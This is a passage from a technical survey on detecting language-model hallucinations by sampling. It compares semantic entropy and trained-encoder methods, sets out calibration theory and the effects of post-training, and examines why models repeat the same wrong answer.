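Right and wrong answers to the same question share a topic and often phrasing, so the encoder can separate them only by the fact that differs. Leaving the question out of the input had a smaller effect, lowering the result from 0.759 to 0.742.

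### How much the trained encoder gains

The main evaluation used six models, three of which answer questions about images, and six datasets that played no part in the training. Each model answered the three datasets of its kind, making 18 combinations, with 20 samples per question. Hoche and colleagues kept each detector's scoring formula and changed only the comparison. AUROC rose in 120 of 126 cases. These are the averages for three of the seven detectors:

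| Detector | Original comparison | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Spread of embeddings | 0.679 | 0.759 |

Kernel language entropy uses graded links between answers instead of grouping them into clusters. It beats semantic entropy by 0.072 with the entailment model but by only 0.030 with the trained encoder, which suggests that graded links help partly by compensating for the entailment model's bad verdicts.

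Bad comparison can make a detector tend to give correct answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. With the entailment model, semantic entropy for Phi 3.5 had an AUROC of 0.458 on TriviaQA and 0.436 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. Both are below the 0.5 expected by chance. The encoder raised the figures to 0.843 and 0.733 on the same answers, so the comparison step must have caused the below-chance results.

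The improvement in ranking doesn't always come with better calibration. With the encoder, the calibration error of the main version of kernel language entropy rose slightly on four of the six datasets, even after Hoche and colleagues had fitted the scores to held-out data.

The size of the gain also depends partly on how they asked the questions. They put no limit on the length or form of the answers, which is realistic for a chatbot but the hardest case for an entailment test. Lamb and colleagues tested one of the same models, Qwen2.5 7B, on TriviaQA with ordinary entailment clustering. Their prompt included ten example questions and answers, which encourages short replies. The table shows the AUROC of entropy computed from cluster sizes.

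| Study and comparison method | Answers | Temperature | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoche and colleagues, entailment model | Unrestricted | 1.0 | 0.677 |
| Hoche and colleagues, trained encoder | Unrestricted | 1.0 | 0.847 |
| Lamb and colleagues, entailment model | Short | 1.0 | 0.755 |
| Lamb and colleagues, entailment model | Short | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| Lamb and colleagues, entailment model | Short | Tuned on other questions | 0.849 |

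The two studies used different numbers of samples and judged correctness differently, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, with short answers and a well-chosen temperature, the old method seems to perform about as well on this dataset as the new encoder does on unrestricted answers. That may be the easier fix for simple factual questions, but it is no use where people want full sentences or explanations.

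Every contrast in the training is between a right answer and a wrong one, so the encoder isn't trained to separate two different wrong answers, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". If it merged them, a model that was guessing would look certain. This probably doesn't happen often, given the overall gains, but Hoche and colleagues don't test it directly.

### Other repairs and their costs

Standardizing answers with fixed rules is the repair that takes the least computation. *Anchor and Check* gives a typical set of rules. For numbers, a program strips currency symbols and thousands separators, then accepts differences of up to about one part in a million. For short text, it ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles. This takes microseconds and produces the same result every time, but it can't match "Bombay" with "Mumbai".

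Comparing dates requires a rule for differing precision. *Anchor and Check* lets a missing month or day match anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, although those two don't match each other. If a program clusters answers using this rule, the result depends on their order. The paper's procedure avoids this by comparing every other answer with one fixed answer. Its main design also uses at most two comparisons, which leaves less room for errors to add up. The paper doesn't evaluate the date rule, because none of its tasks compares answers as dates.

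Detectors can allow for imperfect equivalence verdicts by grading how similar two answers are. One version of kernel language entropy gives each direction of a comparison 1 point for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" implies "Canberra", but the reverse is neutral, so the pair gets 1.5 points out of 2. Strict clustering would separate the two answers completely. "Canberra" and "Sydney" contradict each other in both directions, so they get 0. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* ranked eleven detectors across five models, with this method among the leaders and ordinary semantic entropy in the bottom group.

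*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) links each pair of answers by multiplying an embedding similarity score by a two-way entailment score and taking the square root. A contradictory pair with an embedding similarity of 0.9 and an entailment score of 0.04 gets a link of only 0.19. Each answer can then belong partly to several groups, which removes the dependence on order. Li and Du report more stable scores, particularly with few samples. But an equivalent pair with a low entailment score also gets a weak link, so the formula should protect better against false merges than against false splits.

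The computation needed to compare answers is a serious concern mainly when the judge is a large language model. Checking ten answers in both directions takes 18 model runs if they all agree and 90 if they all differ. With a small entailment model, this adds little. Hoche and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds per question for 20 answers, against 0.03 seconds for their encoder, and Kuhn and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues note that generating the answers takes far more computation than comparing them. With a large judge, 90 calls can easily take more computation than generating the ten answers.

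A judge can also group all the answers in one call. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), the judge receives a list of answers and assigns each a cluster number. The prompt instructs it to ignore hedges such as "I guess" and focus on the core meaning, which is closer to what a detector needs than strict implication. But the prompt also defines equivalence as two-way entailment, so a judge that applies this definition literally could still split a short answer from a longer one.

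### What a perfect comparison would leave

Even a perfect comparison step shows only whether answers agree, not whether they are true. Hoche and colleagues illustrate this with their encoder, which gives two wordings of "The capital of France is Paris" a similarity of 0.975 and two wordings of "The capital of France is Madrid" 0.980. They consider this correct, since the detector is meant to measure the model's consistency.

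Repeated errors therefore put a ceiling on AUROC. Imagine a perfect comparison step and a model whose correct answers are always unanimous. Let r be the fraction of its wrong answers that are unanimous too. These tie with the correct answers and count as half, while every other wrong answer gets a higher entropy than any correct one. The AUROC is

$$(1-r)+\frac{r}{2}=1-\frac{r}{2}$$

If 30% of the wrong answers are unanimous, the detector can't do better than 0.85, however well it recognises paraphrases.

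Better comparison can make the detector less useful when a model repeats the same error. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Sydney" in all ten samples but words it differently, and a poor entailment test splits the answers into clusters of seven, two and one. The entropy is 0.80, so the detector correctly flags the answer as risky, but only because the test failed to recognize the paraphrases as equivalent. A better test would put all ten answers in one cluster, the entropy would fall to zero, and the detector would accept the wrong answer.

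## When does agreement indicate that an answer is correct?

Even if a detector compares answers perfectly, whether a high majority share indicates a correct answer depends on how the model's errors are distributed. That distribution varies with the model, its training and the questions.

### What the majority share estimates

Let π be the probability of the model's most probable answer to a question, counting all wordings of that answer together. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban explain that as the number of samples grows, the share of samples that give the majority answer approaches π, and the majority answer settles on the most probable one. Changing the answer key would not change π, so the majority share measures how much of the model's probability falls on one answer, not whether that answer is correct.

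Taking more samples makes the majority answer more likely to be correct only if the model's most probable answer is correct. If a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time, the majority of 101 samples will be right about 98% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. In both cases, about 60% of the samples typically give the majority answer.

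If the concentration of a model's answers is unrelated to their correctness, the majority share has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, even with very many samples. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that it is also mathematically possible for a model to be nearly unanimous and nearly always wrong on some set of questions.

In practice, agreement and correctness usually go together, though often loosely. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, across 36 combinations of models and datasets, the share of samples that agree tracks accuracy but is not a probability of being correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three OpenAI models, with 50 samples per question. The rank correlation between the share that agreed and whether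 the majority answer was correct was positive in all 12 experimental groups, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship.

### When a high share rules out a wrong majority

A wrong answer can win a large share only if the model's errors pile up on it. Khanbayov and Kurban turn this into a threshold. Let β be the probability of the most common wrong answer, and define

$$L=\frac{1-P(\text{correct})}{\beta}$$

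L is the total probability of all wrong answers divided by the probability of the most common wrong answer. It is 1 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 2 if the most common mistake accounts for half of the total probability of wrong answers.

If the most probable answer is wrong, then π equals β, which is (1 − P(correct))/L by the definition of L and so can't be more than 1/L. The majority answer must therefore be correct if its long-run share is above 1/L.

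| L | Leading wrong answer's part of all wrong probability | Share that guarantees a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of it | None |
| 2 | Half | Above 1/2 |
| 3 | A third | Above 1/3 |

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.4 and gives wrong answers with probability 0.6.

- With L = 1, every wrong answer is "Sydney", which wins with a share of 0.6.
- With L = 2, "Sydney" has 0.3 and "Canberra" wins with 0.4. The majority is right, but its share is too low for the guarantee.
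- With L = 3, "Sydney" has only 0.2, and the 0.4 for "Canberra" is above the threshold of 1/3.

To measure L, Khanbayov and Kurban generated charts from known data and put questions about them to three vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They obtained eight answers per question by redrawing each chart in eight styles instead of by random sampling. Among questions with a wrong majority, the median L was 1.33 for two models and 1.50 for the third, and L was exactly 1 in 27% to 31% of cases. An L of 1.33 arises, for example, when all eight answers are wrong and six of them agree.

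Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring L on generated questions and applying the threshold 1/L to new ones. But L differs from question to question, and calculating it requires the correct answer, which is unknown when the detector is used. The median L among wrong majorities is 1.33, which gives a threshold of 0.75, but up to half of those majorities have a lower L and could exceed that threshold. More than a quarter have an L of 1, so no threshold below 1 would guarantee a correct answer on these charts. A unanimous wrong answer has an L of 1 by definition, so assuming a higher L means assuming that the model makes no self-consistent errors on the question.

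L also depends on the kind of question. For the smallest model, 150 of the 215 wrong majorities were on scatter plots, and L was often close to 1 for scatter plot errors.

Using a model's reasoning mode can also affect how often its wrong answers agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. If the errors were spread evenly, this would mean a drop from between three and four different wrong answers per problem to about two.

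Reasoning also made the models right more often. On average, the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. But when the reasoning models failed, their wrong answers agreed more often. Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel, so majority voting still captured about the same fraction of the available improvement on MATH-500.

### Semantic calibration

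Even without a guarantee for any one question, the share could still be right on average. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call a model semantically calibrated if its long-run majority share matches its accuracy at every level of the share, across a set of questions. If Z is 1 when the most probable answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the condition is

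$$E[Z\mid\pi]=\pi$$

It is surprising that any language model satisfies this condition, because training scores individual tokens without assessing the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for base models, which are trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed.

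Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. If all other answers count as one alternative, the average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$$

Lowering the probability of the leading answer to 0.6 reduces the penalty:

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.673$$

Making the same simple adjustment for every question in the group would therefore improve the model's predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can lower its penalty.

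The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that training finds the improvements a model can easily learn. The adjustment also has to be easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To make every wording of "Paris" slightly less likely, the model must change its probabilities from the first token onwards. They show that this takes little extra computation if the model already represents how likely its answer is to end up meaning "Paris". The model needs to represent only the distribution of its own answers, not which one is correct.

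The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It does not predict this for models trained in other ways, or for answers that follow step-by-step reasoning, where the final answer often depends on steps the model has not yet written.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five examples in the desired style, and the models answered every question 50 times at temperature 1.

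| Model | Style of answer | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or phrase | Good in nearly all tests |
| Base | Full sentence | Good in nearly all tests |
| Base | Step-by-step (maths only) | Poor; share too low for the accuracy |
| Instruction-tuned | Word, phrase or sentence | Often poor; share usually too high |
| Instruction-tuned | Step-by-step (maths only) | Poor; share too low on GSM8K and too high on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

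Even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak model can be well calibrated because its sampled answers disagree on the questions it gets wrong.

When base models reasoned step by step, they were right more often than their agreement indicated. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always correct, but it often made up only a modest share of the sampled answers. An agreement threshold chosen for direct answers would reject many of these correct answers.

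Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed explanation more directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. The models were better calibrated where the add-ons predicted this distribution well. The add-ons predicted badly for step-by-step answers and for sentences from the smallest model.

These results apply to sampling at temperature 1. With one-token answers, for example, a lower temperature makes the most common answer appear more often but no more likely to be correct. The theory also covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, as a likely exception.

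### Repeated errors in a calibrated model

A calibrated model still makes self-consistent errors, but at a predictable rate. If its most probable answer has a probability of 0.95 on each of 1,000 questions, that answer will be wrong on about 50 of them. The chance that ten samples all give that answer is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 0.60, whether it is right or wrong. A detector would therefore assign an entropy of zero to about 570 unanimous correct answers and 30 unanimous wrong ones. Those scores don't identify the wrong answers, but a user who knows that the model is calibrated can expect an error rate of about 5%.

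A model can also be calibrated on a whole set of questions but unreliable on a group of them. Suppose 90% of its sampled answers agree on each of 100 questions about capitals. It is right on all 80 where the capital is the country's best-known city, but on only 10 of the other 20. Its accuracy is 90%, so it is calibrated on the full set. On the 20 harder questions, though, its accuracy is 50% with the same agreement.

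Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theory to separate groups of questions. Roughly, a model should be calibrated on each group if it can easily tell the groups apart and predict its own answers. This works for datasets as different as maths problems and trivia. The theory gives less reason to expect calibration on questions that look ordinary but tend to produce a particular mistake, which is where users most need a warning.

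### How post-training affects calibration

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, in which developers train a base model further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Part of this training often rewards good answers instead of penalizing bad predictions, which changes what the training encourages.

Suppose a model's leading answer is right on 60% of a group of questions, and its second answer is right on the other 40%. If the model gives them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is calibrated and right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). If it always gives the leading answer, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore favours always giving the leading answer, which makes all the samples for a question agree even though that answer is right on only 60% of the questions.

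Nakkiran and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model with two versions that had been trained further. One had trained on example conversations, still by predicting the next token. The other had that training followed by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This last version was much worse calibrated than the other two. The result fits the theory, which predicts calibration only for training that penalizes bad token predictions, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

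*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) made a similar comparison across six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. It used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and took the probability of each option letter as the model's confidence. It also separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat template, the fixed format that marks user and assistant text.

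| Version | Average accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Instruction tuning made the models slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated, and the chat template added a little to the calibration error. The effect varied widely, with the error rising from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tried three ways of prompting the models for a confidence estimate, and the base version had the lowest calibration error for every model and method.

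They did not sample several answers to the same question. But when the answer is a single letter, the letter's probability is the share of answers it would make up over many samples at temperature 1, so the result should also apply to agreement on such questions. It is weaker evidence about open-ended answers, for which the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues are more direct.

Ding measured agreement in two post-trained OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. On average, 89% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched its majority answer, but that answer was right only 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less, at 82%, but its majority answer was right more often, at 52%. Ding suggests that post-training may be responsible, but the data don't include the base versions needed to test this.

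Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.30 to 0.22. The average share barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79, while accuracy rose from 52% to 58%. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning made base models worse calibrated. A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4.1 mini's share started far above its accuracy, so higher accuracy brought the two closer together, whereas a base model that is already calibrated has no such gap.

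### Training a model on its own consensus

Developers can also train for agreement directly, by fine-tuning a model on its own majority answers as if they were correct. This needs no human labels. Khanbayov and Kurban did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of their vision-language models. They trained it on its majority answers to 250 questions about five types of chart, then tested it on those types and on two others, pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes.

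In all five runs of the experiment, the accuracy of the majority answer fell, by 3.6 to 21.2 percentage points on the five types used in training and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on the two new types. On the new types, the model's answers agreed with each other more after training in every run, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have seen an improvement. The accuracy of single answers also fell in every run on the new types. On the training types, it fell in three runs and rose by one point or less in the other two.

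Khanbayov and Kurban explain that training on consensus concentrates a model's answers without making the most common answer more likely to be correct. When the most common answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat the error more consistently, which also lowers L.

This explains why agreement became less trustworthy, but it can't fully explain the fall in accuracy. If training had only strengthened the existing majorities, the majority answers and their accuracy would have stayed the same. Single answers would have become more accurate on average, because before training this model's majority answers were right 70% of the time and its single answers 64%. Training must therefore have turned some correct majorities into wrong ones, possibly because fine-tuning on so few questions damaged the model's ability to read charts.

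Kaya and colleagues earlier reported gains from consensus training on nine benchmarks. Khanbayov and Kurban stress that their experiment is not a replication of that work, because the images, the models and the way of combining answers all differ. They tested one model with one training configuration on artificial charts, so their result shows that consensus training can do serious harm but not how often it does.

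### How few samples exaggerate certainty

So far π has been the largest cluster's share of a very large number of samples. With few samples, the measured share is too high on average, because a cluster that is overrepresented by chance is more likely to be the largest. With a single sample, the share is always 1.

Khanbayov and Kurban give the example of four possible answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Two samples agree with probability 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34. The share is 1 when they agree and 0.5 when they don't, so it averages 0.67, although the true value is 0.5. Entropy is biased towards certainty as well, because a small sample misses some of the answers:

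| Samples | Average majority share | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 1.22 |

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look overconfident in a test with only a few samples per question. This effect is unlikely to explain the overconfidence that Nakkiran et al. and Ding found, since both studies used 50.

One alternative to the majority share is the fraction of all pairs of samples that agree. On average, this equals the probability that two random answers match, however many samples there are. In the example, that probability is 0.34. For ten samples split seven, two and one, 22 of the 45 pairs agree, which gives 0.49. Switching to this measure hardly changed how well agreement ranked answers in Khanbayov and Kurban's tests, so the majority share's bias matters mainly to someone who reads it as a probability.

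The main problem with estimating entropy is that a sample can miss some meanings. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues consider a distribution in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest has a probability of 0.088, so ten samples will miss it about 40% of the time.

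A standard correction starts by estimating the total probability of the unseen meanings. The Good–Turing method, which ecologists also use to allow for species they have not yet observed, takes the fraction of samples that are alone in their cluster. In a split of seven, two and one, one sample in ten is alone, so the estimate is 0.1. The observed meanings then have an estimated total probability, or coverage, of C = 0.9. If p_k is the share of cluster k and M the number of samples, the corrected entropy is

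$$H=-\sum_k\frac{C p_k\ln(C p_k)}{1-(1-C p_k)^M}$$

Multiplying each p_k by C reserves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability Cp_k appears at least once in M samples. Dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight, to make up for similarly rare meanings that the sample missed. For the seven-two-one split, the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00.

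McCabe and colleagues combine the Good–Turing estimate with a second estimate of the number of meanings, which they calculate from the entailment scores between answers. They tested the combined estimator on five models and four datasets, comparing the entropy from ten samples with a reference value from 100. It had the lowest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral 7B on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, its error was 0.68, compared with 1.37 for the ordinary formula.

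It was also better than the other entropy formulas at giving wrong answers higher risk scores than correct ones. But using the estimated number of meanings as the risk score worked better still, so a more accurate estimate of entropy is not necessarily the best way to find errors.

The reference values came from the same type of clustering, so they include any false splits. McCabe and colleagues note that such splits can raise the entropy estimate, while small samples lower it. Correcting only the small-sample bias could move the estimate further from the true entropy.

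McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that no method can remove the bias in every case. Their estimator starts with a trial value for the total unseen probability and divides it equally among an estimated number of unseen meanings. It then calculates how much probability a sample of the same size as the one observed should miss, and searches for the trial value that equals this amount. In simulations with ten samples, SENECA had the lowest average error for all eight families of distribution when there were more categories than samples.

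Neither correction changes the score of a unanimous set. If all ten samples fall in one cluster, no cluster contains just one sample, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability is zero. The equation that SENECA solves also gives zero, so the corrected entropy stays at zero even though the model might sometimes give a different answer. An answer with a probability of 0.74 would produce ten matching samples about 5% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.94 would produce 50 matching samples about as often.

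## Why would a model give the same wrong answer every time?

For a wrong answer to have an even chance of appearing in all of ten samples, the model must give it a probability of about 0.93. Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain this, since a model that lacks the answer should spread its guesses over several answers, so something else must favour one particular mistake. Experiments have shown that patterns in the training data, a change of prompt or step-by-step reasoning can do this. The most familiar explanation is that models repeat misconceptions from real text, but the evidence for it is less direct.

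### Misconceptions in the training text

A base model learns to continue text, whether or not the text is true. If nearly every training passage about Australia's capital identified it as Sydney, the model would answer "Sydney" nearly every time. If the false passages contradicted each other instead, its wrong answers would vary.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in experiments on synthetic datasets. They call a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in correct answers. Delusions became more common when more of the training data was false, and when the false statements were consistent with each other.

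Real training text contains errors too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists them among the causes of false answers and cites earlier work in which models reproduced them, but does not analyse the effect formally.

The usual test of inherited misconceptions is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied semantic entropy to it, sampling five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. The entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, so wrong answers were slightly less consistent, but the AUROC was only 0.58. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across the four models in the paper's main comparison.

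Both averages are very low, but they don't show how many wrong answers were unanimous. If entropy were calculated by counting how many of the five samples gave each answer, it would be 0 when all five agreed and at least 0.50 otherwise. An average of 0.115 would then mean that at least 77% of the wrong answers were unanimous. But scores limited to those values would have a standard deviation larger than the reported 0.142, so the entropy can't have been calculated from simple counts.

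Cho and colleagues explain the result by saying that models inherit common misconceptions and assert them confidently. That is plausible, but they neither examined the models' training text nor changed it, so the test doesn't show where the models picked up the mistakes. It does show that semantic entropy does badly on questions that invite a popular mistake.

### How true statements can teach a wrong answer

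A model can learn to repeat an error from text that contains no false statements. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* using 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes, including birth city, university and employer. They trained small models on accurate descriptions of half of them and kept others for testing.

The experiment controlled how strongly a surname predicted a person's attributes. With probability ρ, the surname determined the attribute, and otherwise the program picked one at random. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the surname Petrov is linked to the birthplace Moscow. A model that has learned this pattern will answer "Moscow" about 90% of the time when asked where an unfamiliar Petrov was born. That answer is right for about nine in ten new Petrovs. For a Petrov born in Kazan it is wrong, but ten sampled answers will still all be "Moscow"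 about 35% of the time.

As ρ rose, detectors became much worse at finding invented answers, and most failed at 0.9. Wang and colleagues also trained models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The models refused less often when correlations were stronger, and increasing their size from 100 million to a billion parameters didn't help. The detectors in this experiment used token probabilities, attention or internal activations instead of repeated sampling, so the results are direct evidence about overconfidence but only indirect evidence about agreement.

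A simplified mathematical model suggests that this failure is hard to avoid. Suppose every case has a label of +1 or −1. In one region, a surface feature such as a surname predicts the label 99% of the time, and in another the label is a coin flip. The average label in a positive part of the first region is

$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-1)=0.98$$

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a predictor that fits all its training examples and still generalizes well will output a value close to 0.98 for new cases there. Any fixed confidence threshold below 0.98 therefore passes the exceptions too. A predictor that only memorizes its examples avoids this problem, but it can't make useful guesses about new cases.

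For real models, the researchers had to estimate the strength of an association. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models questions from SimpleQA, repeating each question ten times. They took the Wikipedia articles that mention either the subject of the question or the model's answer, and calculated the fraction that mention both. The higher this fraction, the more consistently the models repeated their most common answer.

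This is only a correlation. Names that often appear together are often the right answer, and the published averages appear to include correct answers as well as wrong ones. The results for the two smaller models are stronger evidence, because most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the highest overlap, and more knowledge of those subjects would not explain that. But these detectors did not compare repeated answers.

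### Less popular subjects

Models know less about subjects that few people write about, so they should make more errors on them. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined which of those errors come with high confidence. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. On PopQA, whose questions cover subjects of widely varying popularity, confident errors were most frequent for subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month.

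Rarity can explain why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it repeats the same wrong one. Base models mostly assigned low probabilities to their guesses about unfamiliar subjects, and confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the post-trained versions. Huang and colleagues took the questions that had produced confident errors in a post-trained model and sampled ten more answers to each. For 68.4% of the errors, all ten answers repeated the same false name.

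The sampling rule accounts for part of that 68.4%. At each step it kept only the most probable tokens that together reached a probability of 0.9. If one token has a probability of 0.95, the model has to choose it every time. The figure also combines confident errors on all subjects, so it doesn't show that errors about obscure subjects are especially repetitive.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

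Models sometimes repeat an error even though they can give the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models' answers to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

They first checked what each model knew by showing it three example questions with answers, then asking the test question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if it consistently gave the dataset's answer.

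Simhi and colleagues then asked the same question after a harmless introduction. In the "Child" version, the user describes a big school project and asks for help with the tricky parts. In the "Alice-Bob" version, two students are taking a hard general-knowledge test that they only need to pass, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. If the greedy answer no longer contained the right answer, they counted it as a hallucination despite knowledge. They discarded doubtful cases, such as synonyms and near-matches in spelling, which removed 10% to 45% of the candidates.

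They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's
- semantic entropy, from ten samples at temperature 1 and one at 0.1

The threshold for each measure was the value that best separated these hallucinations from correct answers, using equal numbers of both. For Mistral 7B with the Child introduction on TriviaQA, about 20% of the hallucinations had a token probability above the threshold of 0.5. Across the settings tested, the share was between 10% and 40%. Many of the errors also counted as certain under semantic entropy.

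The 20% is not a rate of self-consistent errors, because an answer with a probability of 0.5 would appear in all ten samples only about once in 1,000 sets. Hallucinations were also uncommon in this setting, with 691 against 18,916 answers that stayed correct. The hallucinations above the threshold therefore make up about 0.7% of the questions.

Four of the paper's examples show what changed:

| Question | Answer in the knowledge test | Answer after the introduction | Semantic entropy |
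|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the song "The Climb"? | Alexander | Miley Cyrus | 0 |
| Who was the publisher of the third *Harry Potter* book? | Scholastic | J.K. Rowling | 0 |
| What is the measure of the number of species in an area? | Biodiversity | Species richness | 0 |
| Who played the mother in *Lost in Space*? | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.23 |

The first two are real errors. Cyrus sang the song and Rowling wrote the book, so the model may have given each name because it is the one most strongly associated with the subject, though Simhi and colleagues don't test this. The last two are hardly errors. "Species richness" is the standard term for the number of species in an area, and Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake. The counts therefore include some correct answers that differ from the dataset's.

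Simhi and colleagues compared the two introductions to check whether the confident errors were noise. Of the TriviaQA questions on which Mistral made a confident error with either introduction, 28% produced one with both. Random selections of the same number of hallucinations overlapped by only 5%. With certainty measured by semantic entropy, the figures were 16% and 4%. Some questions are therefore prone to confident errors, and the cause isn't tied to one introduction.

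A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the models had the right answers stored. It changed their internal activations during generation in a direction meant to make answers more factual, which should help only if the correct answer is stored in the model. This removed up to 22% of the hallucinations on questions the models had answered correctly before, but less than 8% on questions they had consistently failed.

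Together, the two studies show that changing the prompt can make a model give a confident wrong answer to a question it can otherwise answer correctly, but not which part of the change is responsible. The knowledge test used three example questions and the later prompts used only one, so the prompts differed in more than the story about school or exams.

These errors also seem to differ from the ones Huang and colleagues studied. In over 35% of Huang's confident errors, the correct name ranked below 50th among the model's candidate tokens, and classifiers trained on the model's internal activations detected no sign that it held the right name. Simhi and colleagues started from questions the model could answer, so they would have excluded most such cases.

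### Preferences for an option's position

Other errors persist when the prompt changes. The participants in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1, every participant who asked got a confident wrong answer, meaning that at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. Typically only two or three participants asked each question, so "every participant" is a weaker condition than it sounds.

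GPQA questions are multiple choice, so a model may also repeat a wrong answer because it tends to pick a particular letter when unsure, regardless of what that option says. Ding tested this by shuffling the options. He used 48 questions, with the correct answer under each letter 12 times, and drew 50 samples for the original order and for each of two random orders.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
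| Majority accuracy, original order | 50% | 46% |
| Majority accuracy, shuffled | 29% | 39% |
| Questions where the majority chose the same content in all three orders | 35% | 56% |
| Majority answers that were "D" (25% if even) | About 16% | About 15% |

Both models avoided "D" before and after shuffling, regardless of the option's content. Changing the order changed the content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer on nearly two-thirds of the questions. Ding concludes that a meaningful share of the agreement on GPQA comes from the position of the options.

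The experiment doesn't measure how large that share is. Some of the majorities that changed may have been narrow enough for any small disturbance to overturn. The fall in accuracy is also puzzling, because a preference for certain letters should not lower overall accuracy much when the correct answers are evenly spread from the start. The fall could be partly chance, since there were so few questions and the confidence intervals overlap. It could also have happened because the model had seen the questions in their original order during training, which Ding did not test.

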